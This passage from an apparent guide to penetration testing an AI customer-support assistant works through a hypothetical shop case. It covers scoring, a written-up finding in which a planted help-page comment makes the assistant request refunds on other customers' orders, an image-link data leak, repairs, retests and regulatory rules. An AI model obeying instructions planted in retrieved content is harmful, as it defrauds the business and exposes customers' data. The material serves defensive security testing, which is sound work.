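Suppose the testers give the refund fault a CVSS score of 5.3 (Medium). The assistant gets one point for autonomy, because it pays refunds without human involvement, and another for letting natural language control its tools. It gets half a point each for its tools, its use of context, its unpredictability, its incomplete logs, its memory within a chat and its contact with the staff assistant. It gets zero for changing identity and for modifying itself. *F* is therefore 5. With *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, the score is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 7.6 (High).

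The score is less precise than it looks. If the testers judged the shop's existing defences to be partial mitigation, it would drop to 6.3 and the finding would be Medium again. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can show otherwise. It also says that the scoring system's designers agreed on the minimum value of *M* among themselves, and that this value still needs checking against real data.

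A larger problem appears when testers score several faults in the same assistant. If *F*, *T* and *M* stay the same, the formula becomes 4.85 + 0.515 × CVSS, so the faults keep their CVSS order and even a trivial fault with a CVSS score of 1 comes out at 5.4, or Medium. Assessors can reduce this effect by scoring the ten factors separately for each fault. OWASP describes the added amount as specific to the vulnerability, but its scoring instructions mostly describe the agent as a whole.

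Neither system uses the measured success rate, so the refund fault would get the same score if the attack worked in all 50 chats instead of eight. AIVSS also has no factor for irreversible harm, although OWASP's own testing guidance calls for assessing it. The shop's testers should therefore put the success rate and a written reason beside any score. OWASP advises against averaging AIVSS scores, comparing them directly with CVSS scores, or treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4.

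AIVSS is perhaps most useful for showing where to make a repair. If a fault scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS, most of the risk comes from what the agent is allowed to do. In such cases, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or requiring human approval, instead of concentrating on the technical fault.

### A complete finding

This is how the testers might write up the refund attack. The text of the comment is in a restricted annex.

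| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A comment on a help page can refund the attacker's order from another customer's chat |
| Severity | High. CVSS 5.3, AIVSS 7.6. The attack takes money, needs only a customer account and a paid order, and raised no alarm. |
| Version | Frozen test copy 3.2, with the model, prompt and filter settings in the version record. All defences on. Payment service in test mode. |
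| What an attacker must know | That the permission check relies on the customer number in the tool call. The testers learned this from refused calls and the code. An outsider might find it by trial and error. |
| Steps | 1. Customer A buys an item and posts comment A-14 under the returns page. 2. Customer B opens a new chat and asks a question from list Q-3. 3. The tester checks the payment log. 4. The tester resets the order and repeats from step 2. |
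| Result | 50 chats. Retrieval returned the comment in 43. The model requested the refund in 8 (16%, 95% interval 7.2% to 29.1%). The permission check approved all 8, and the payment service paid £80 each time. |
| How the testers counted success | A payment in the log, whatever the assistant's reply said |
| Test without the model | The permission check approved the same request when a tester sent it directly. |
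| Live site | Affected. It paid one £5 test refund between the testers' accounts. |
| Consequence | An attacker can keep goods and recover up to £100 per order. The requests come from innocent customers' chats, which makes the attacker harder to trace. |
| Cause | The permission check takes the customer's identity from text that the model wrote. |
| Immediate action | Send all refunds to staff until the repair is live. |
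| Lasting repair | Take the customer's identity from the login session. Raise an alarm when a chat requests a refund on somebody else's order. |
| Not tested | The same fault through delivery notes or photos |
| Evidence | Chat logs, retrieved passages, tool calls and payment records, items E-31 to E-90 |

The finding gives the model's rate and the permission check's result separately because they need different repairs. The model wrote the forbidden request in only 16 per cent of chats, but the check approved it every time. A developer who read only the overall rate might try to lower it by rewording the system prompt and leave the faulty check unrepaired.

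### The rest of the report

The findings are the longest part of the report, but readers also need to know what the testers did and what they left out. The shop's report contains:

- a one-page summary of the main risks and the most urgent repairs
- the scope, dates and rules of engagement, with any departures from them
- the version record, and a note of which defences were on for each set of results
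- the methods, tools and judging rules
- the coverage table, including everything marked "not tested"
- the findings, in order of severity
- the attacks that failed, with the number of attempts for each
- whether the shop's staff or alarms noticed the successful attacks
- the retest results, which the testers add later
- a restricted annex with attack texts and evidence

Failed attacks are useful to the next testers, but people tend to leave them out of the report because they make dull reading. If the next testers know that 90 chat messages failed to obtain another customer's record, they can start somewhere else, or repeat those messages after the shop changes its model.

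The developers should check a draft of the report for factual errors, such as a wrong version number. They may also dispute a severity rating, but if the testers change one, the report should give the reason.

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends two reports. The testers first write a report describing the attacks and the risk to the system. The managers responsible for the system then write a final report, which also covers the effect on the business and proposes improvements. This division suits the shop, because the testers can show that an £80 refund is possible but don't know how many fraudulent refunds the shop could absorb. The institute also wants the testers' report kept under strict security, since it would help an attacker.

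### Repairing the cause

The quickest response to the refund finding is to delete the comment and add its wording to a filter. This blocks only the attack as worded in the report, so a developer who reruns the steps will see no refunds, but an attacker who rewords the comment will still get the money.

To find a better repair, the developers can ask what the attack would still need if they changed each part of the application:

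| Change | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| Block the comment's wording | Write the same thing differently |
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in comments | Try again until the model disobeys |
| Stop retrieving comments | Use a delivery note or a photo |
| Take the customer's identity from the login session | Mislead the customer, but not obtain this refund |

The last change removes the cause of the payment. The others shouldn't count as the repair for this finding, but they may still be worth making, because fewer false requests would reach the permission check and fewer customers would read a false promise.

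The same mistake may exist elsewhere, so the developers should search the code for every place where a tool relies on a customer number written by the model. If the order look-up does, an attacker may be able to read another customer's order the same way, even though no tester tried it.

The email leaks because the chat page loads images from any server. The developers can allow images only from the shop's own server, after checking that this server, unlike the approved service in EchoLeak, won't fetch outside addresses on request. The model may still write the image link, but the customer's browser won't contact the attacker.

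Some findings have no such repair. If the assistant sometimes repeats a false returns policy from a comment, the developers can stop retrieving comments and have the assistant quote the official page, but they can't prove that it will never misstate the policy. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists filters, separation of system and user text, and further training as measures that help with varied inputs and outputs, but says they are not guaranteed to prevent threats reliably. In these cases, the finding should state a target rate and how many attempts the retest will need, or the shop should record that it accepts the remaining risk.

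The institute also recommends acting in stages. At the shop, the emergency measure is to send every refund to staff. Removing comments from retrieval can follow the next day, and the permission check needs a change that someone has reviewed and tested. The shop should write down when it will lift the emergency measure, or staff may still be approving £5 refunds by hand a year later.

### The retest

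The testers first repeat the original attack on the frozen, unrepaired copy. If it no longer works there, something else has changed, such as the provider's model, and its failure on the repaired version would prove little. They then run the same tests on the repaired version:

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Request with the attacker's customer number, sent directly to the permission check | Approved | Refused |
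| Original comment, 50 chats | 8 requests, 8 refunds | 9 requests, no refunds |
| New comments and delivery notes, 40 chats | 5 requests, 5 refunds | 6 requests, no refunds |
| Legitimate refunds requested by customers, 40 | 40 paid | 40 paid |
| Legitimate refunds entered by staff for customers who telephone, 10 | 10 paid | None paid |

The original comment produced no refunds in 50 chats, and the evidence for the repair is much stronger than the 5.8 per cent bound alone. The model wrote the forbidden request nine times, so the testers know that the attack reached the permission check and that the check refused it. The direct test confirms the refusal without depending on the model. If the model had written no requests in the retest, the 50 chats would not have tested the repaired code.

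The new variants test whether the developers repaired the cause or only blocked the reported wording. The testers should write them after the repair and keep them from the developers until the retest is over. They should also include attacks on the repair itself, such as logging out halfway through a refund or switching accounts in the same browser.

The last row of the table shows why a retest needs legitimate requests. When a customer telephones, an employee enters the refund, so the login session belongs to the employee and the new check refuses the refund. The repair would have passed a retest made up only of attacks, and the shop would have learned of the problem from callers' complaints. The developers add a separate permission for telephone staff, and the testers rerun every test in the table and also try to use that permission from a customer's chat.

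If the only repair is a new line in the system prompt, the testers have to rely on the attack's success rate. For the email leak, they would need 299 chats without a leak to conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent, and that result would cover only the comments and questions they used. Restricting the images is easier to verify, because the testers can try every image notation that the chat page accepts and check whether the browser contacts an outside server.

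The testers then mark each finding as repaired, partly repaired, not repaired or not retested, and record the version and date. "Partly repaired" needs an explanation, for example that the shop has corrected the permission check but not yet added the alarm.

Finally, the developers add each finding to their regression tests. They add the request with the wrong customer number to the cases for the permission check, the planted comment to the slower tests of the whole assistant, and the telephone refunds to the legitimate requests. The testers keep some of their new variants as a held-out set for later tests.

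## Who relies on a penetration test report, and how long it stays valid

After the retest, the shop has a report, a record of repairs and a larger regression suite. People who took no part in the test will now use the report to make decisions. Suppose a chain of garden centres wants to license the assistant for its own website. The readers might include:

| Reader | Decision | What they need from the report |
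|---|---|---|
| The shop's manager | What to repair first and which risks to accept | Losses in money and data, the cost of repairs, and anything untested |
| The garden-centre chain | Whether to let the assistant deal with its customers | Evidence about the version it will run, and any open findings |
| An auditor | Whether the shop met a stated requirement | Dates, scope, method, the testers' qualifications and proof of the retest |
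| A regulator | Whether a company controls risks to other people | Causes, and a repair plan with names and dates |

A report can satisfy one of these readers and be of little use to another. An auditor checking for a yearly penetration test may accept one that covered only the web server, but the chain would learn nothing about the assistant from it.

The developers' own notes seldom satisfy anyone outside the team. If the chain reads that version C of the filter blocked 45 of 60 attacks, it can't tell whether the attacks were difficult, whether somebody dropped a few awkward ones, or what the team never thought to try. The notes also cover several versions, and the people who wrote them would like the filter to look good. The notes are still useful alongside a report, especially the regression results, which show what has changed since the testers left.

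### Independence and competence

Independent testers have no stake in the result and don't report to anyone who does. Competent testers are likely to find the faults that exist. Hiring an outside firm helps with independence but doesn't guarantee competence.

An independent tester doesn't always have to come from an outside firm. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) lets a company use its own staff for penetration tests if they are qualified and organisationally independent. At the shop, someone from the warehouse software team with a different manager might qualify, but the filter's developer would not. An outside firm may also have a conflict of interest, since it probably hopes the shop will hire it again.

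The council suggests assessing testers' competence by looking at their certifications and the length, type and scope of their experience. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets minimum requirements for the most demanding tests of financial firms. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red team testing, and at least two more testers with two years each. Neither document requires experience with language models, so a team could meet the Commission's criteria without having attempted a prompt injection.

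OWASP has published criteria for evaluating AI red teaming vendors, listed on its *Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. The shop could also run a practical trial by restoring the old permission-check fault in a test copy and paying each candidate firm for one day's work. A firm that spends the day typing jailbreaks into the chat will probably miss the fault. A good firm might miss it too, so the shop should look at how the testers worked as well as what they found.

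The PCI council considers that a penetration test that finds nothing usually reflects the tester's shortcomings rather than good security. That suspicion is reasonable for the first test of an assistant with five text routes and a refund tool, but it would be unfair to a team that spent two days rechecking one repaired tool.

### Card payments

PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law. Card brands and acquirers (the banks that process card payments for merchants) decide who has to comply. *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, a guide from the security vendor Bright Defense, identifies version 4.0.1 as current and reports that the council invited comments on it between 3 June and 20 July 2026.

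Companies subject to the penetration testing requirements must test from inside and outside their network at least once every 12 months, and again after any significant upgrade or change. A vulnerability scan alone does not meet these requirements. Companies must also fix exploitable weaknesses according to risk and retest to verify the fixes.

The required test focuses on the cardholder data environment, the systems that handle card data. If the payment company handles all the shop's card details and the assistant can't reach them, the test may leave out the assistant. The test could need to include it if customers paste card numbers into the chat and the shop keeps them in its logs. The shop should ask its acquirer which systems are in scope. The chain shouldn't treat a PCI DSS test as evidence about the assistant unless the report names the assistant.

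### Banks and other financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. The *DORA* guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, describes testing critical systems at least once a year, with further tests after larger changes, incidents or upgrades. DORA lists penetration testing as one of several methods, so the yearly test doesn't have to be a penetration test.

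Some firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate attackers who might realistically target that firm. Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, a reprint of the law, gives a minimum frequency of once every three years, although the authority may change this. The tests take place on live systems.

The Commission's regulation determines which firms must do this. They include the largest banks, and payment institutions that processed more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the authority decides the risk doesn't justify a test. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks and uses at least three scenarios. The staff who defend the systems aren't told about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. Firms may use internal testers under certain conditions, but they must hire external ones for every third test.

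None of this applies directly to a kettle shop, but it could matter if the shop licensed its assistant to a bank for a critical or important function. DORA, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires contracts for such services to oblige the supplier to cooperate in the bank's threat-led tests and to give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, before putting them on the market. Under Article 15, the systems must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities.

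These duties have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems embedded in products, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

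Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, classed as models with systemic risk, have had to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

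Neither set of duties explicitly requires a formal penetration test of an application. A provider of a high-risk system could use one as part of its evidence. A shop's support assistant doesn't appear to be high-risk, but an AI system that assessed whether EU customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments probably would be. The shop can't rely on its model developer's adversarial testing to check its refund code, because the developer has never seen that code.

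So none of these three sets of rules clearly requires a formal penetration test of the shop's assistant, and IMDA's kit is voluntary. A requirement is most likely to come from a contract with a customer, such as the garden-centre chain. A clause that only requires "an annual penetration test" would be too vague, because the shop could comply by testing only its web server. The contract should name the assistant, its tools and text routes, the minimum number of tester-days, and the changes that require a new test.

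### Reading a summary letter

The full report would help an attacker, so the shop may give the chain only a one-page letter from the testers. Suppose it reads: "In May we completed a penetration test of the shop's AI support assistant, following OWASP guidance. We found no critical vulnerabilities. The shop has addressed all high-risk findings."

This sounds reassuring, but "no critical vulnerabilities" would have been true before any repairs, because the testers rated the refund fault and the email leak High, not Critical. "Addressed" could mean that the shop repaired a fault, accepted it or plans to look at it next year. "OWASP guidance" could refer to several documents with different scopes. In October, the chain sends the shop eight questions:

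| Subject | Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which version did you test, and which will we run? | Tested 3.2. The chain would run 3.9, which has a different model. |
| Scope | Which text routes, tools and attack goals did you include? | Chat, comments, photos and delivery notes, with attempts to obtain refunds, customer records and outgoing data |
| Days | How much time went on attacks? | 13 tester-days out of 20 |
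| Access | What did the testers know, and what help did they get? | Only what a customer could see on the first day, then the code, prompts and logs |
| Defences active | Which defences were on for each result? | All of them for nine tester-days, and all but one for four |
| Exclusions | What did you leave out or not finish? | Tracking results, and sending data out through photo uploads |
| Open findings | What remains, including risks you accepted? | No alarm for refund requests on strangers' orders. The assistant still sometimes promises a false refund. |
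| Retest | Who checked the repairs, and on which version? | The same testers, on 3.3 |

The answers show that the chain would run a model nobody has formally tested, though this doesn't mean the assistant is unsafe. The chain can ask for a short test of version 3.9, or for the tracking tool to stay off until someone has tested it.

A reader who sees the word "passed" in such a letter would need to know who set the threshold, because IMDA considers that no universal safety baseline can suit every application. The PCI council goes further and regards pass and fail as the wrong categories for a penetration test.

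Even the authority's attestation of a threat-led test may not show how the test went. It must give the dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions that the testers didn't test, whether the firm used internal testers, and the length of the attack phase. It doesn't have to include findings or repairs. Those belong in a separate summary report, along with the causes of successful attacks, the goals the testers failed to reach, and any "leg-ups" (help they received when stuck).

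A supplier can answer questions from those who rely on its penetration test report without revealing how to repeat an attack. Under PCI DSS, shared hosting providers can give customers redacted results as evidence, as long as the results still show that the testing met the requirements.

### How results age

Some results go out of date faster than others. In the retest, the model wrote the forbidden refund request in nine of 50 chats, and the permission check blocked all nine. Version 3.9 uses a new model, which might write the request in two chats out of 50, or in 40. The permission check should still block every one, provided that nobody has changed its code or the login system that supplies the customer's identity.

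Results can also become outdated even when the shop changes nothing. The testers sent 240 chat messages without obtaining a refund, but they used techniques known in May. If someone publishes a better technique in August, those failed attempts are little evidence that the application would resist it. OWASP therefore recommends rerunning the test and also reconsidering which attacks to use as the state of the art changes.

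The shop can decide in advance what each kind of change requires:

| Change | What may no longer be true | Testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a provider's update to the current one | Every success rate that depends on the model | Full regression suite, new held-out attacks and adaptive attacks. Repeat the attacks in the report. |
| Edited system prompt | Rates for refusals, leaks and forbidden tool calls | Full regression suite, including legitimate requests. Add adaptive attacks if the edit concerns refunds or private data. |
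| New filter or threshold | The filter's miss rate and false refusal rate | Held-out attacks and legitimate messages, then a test of the whole assistant |
| New tool | The claim that successful attacks can't cause certain kinds of harm | Direct tests of its permission check, then an independent test of each text route to the tool before launch |
| Wider permissions, such as a £500 refund limit | The severity of earlier findings | Boundary cases in code, a review of accepted risks, and an independent test if the possible loss is much larger |
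| New data source | The list of routes by which attackers can reach the model | Access tests and planted instructions, with an independent test if outsiders can write to the source |
| New way of displaying replies | The claim that replies can't send data out | Every link and image notation that the page accepts |
| Newly published attack | Failed attacks of the same kind | Try it on the current version within days. Call in the testers if it works and the cause is unclear. |
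| No known change for 12 months | Assumptions that nobody has questioned lately | A new formal test, preferably with at least one new tester |

Suppose the shop lets the assistant read product reviews. This adds a sixth text route and, with three attack goals, three more combinations to test. The agreed minimum for those three is 60 attempts in total.

PCI DSS lists changes that a company must evaluate as potentially significant, including new software in the card environment, major upgrades, changes in the flow of account data, and changes to suppliers or their services. A provider's new model could count as a supplier change if it supports the card environment. A one-line edit to a system prompt doesn't clearly fit anything on the list, although it may alter the assistant's behaviour more than a new server would.

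Small changes can also add up. Suppose the shop adds product reviews in June and a gift-voucher tool in July, and tests each by itself. Neither test shows whether a malicious review can trigger a voucher. The developers should therefore compare each release with the version the outside testers last examined, as well as with the previous release.

The rules limit how long a firm may wait between tests, but they don't guarantee that results stay valid for 12 months or three years. A more useful letter would state that its results apply to version 3.2 and list the changes that would make them outdated.

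### The case against periodic tests

Critics of periodic testing argue that a yearly test is too infrequent for software that changes every week. If the shop makes 52 changes a year and each has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65 per cent. If only the yearly test can find a fault, it will remain for six months on average.

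Large formal tests take even longer. In a threat-led test under DORA, the attacks take at least 12 weeks, the defenders may take another ten to submit their report, and the firm then has eight weeks to send its summary to the authority. That adds up to 30 weeks, not counting the authority's own checks, and a team that edits its prompt weekly could have changed it 30 times by then.

Running formal tests more often doesn't solve this. Weekly tests at £20,000 each would cost the shop £1.04 million a year. Each test also takes two weeks, so every tested version would be out of date before its test ended.

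A yearly penetration test can stay useful through many prompt edits if it concentrates on parts that change slowly, such as permissions, tool accounts and the separation of customers' data. The shop may edit its prompt every Monday but leave the permission check alone for a year. The refund fault was in one of these slow-changing parts. However, the test stays useful only if the shop keeps its important limits in code. If the refund limit exists only in the system prompt, a Monday edit can make the test result invalid.

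### The case against continuous internal tests

Developers could instead run automated tests after every change. If the tests catch 80 per cent of new serious faults immediately, the chance that at least one gets through during the year falls from 65 to about 19 per cent.

The developers can't easily know that the figure is 80 per cent, because their tests cover only the faults they have imagined. Running their refund cases every night for a year would not have found the fault in the permission check, since no case used somebody else's customer number.

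Independence is also hard to maintain in a team with a release date. A developer whose test blocks the launch may feel pressure to relax the threshold, and no outsider will see that decision.

Outsiders can contribute to continuous testing. The hired testers could write 50 new attacks every three months and keep them from the developers until the tests are run. A separate internal team could control the thresholds. Both PCI DSS and the Commission's regulation allow internal testers under stated conditions, so the objection to all internal testing is too broad.

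Depth is harder to add. The PCI council describes penetration testing as a highly manual process, in which a tester often chains several weaknesses together. Two people found the refund fault by reading 12 refused tool calls and wondering where the customer number came from. An automated service sold as "continuous penetration testing" may find similar faults if people or capable AI agents investigate its results, but a buyer should ask who or what investigates them and for how many hours.

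The shop could run its own tests after every change, keep the yearly formal test, and pay one tester for two days each quarter to examine new tools and data sources. At £1,000 a day, the quarterly visits would add £8,000 a year to the £20,000 cost of the formal test. If the shop adds a tool between visits, it should bring the next visit forward or leave the tool switched off until the tester arrives.
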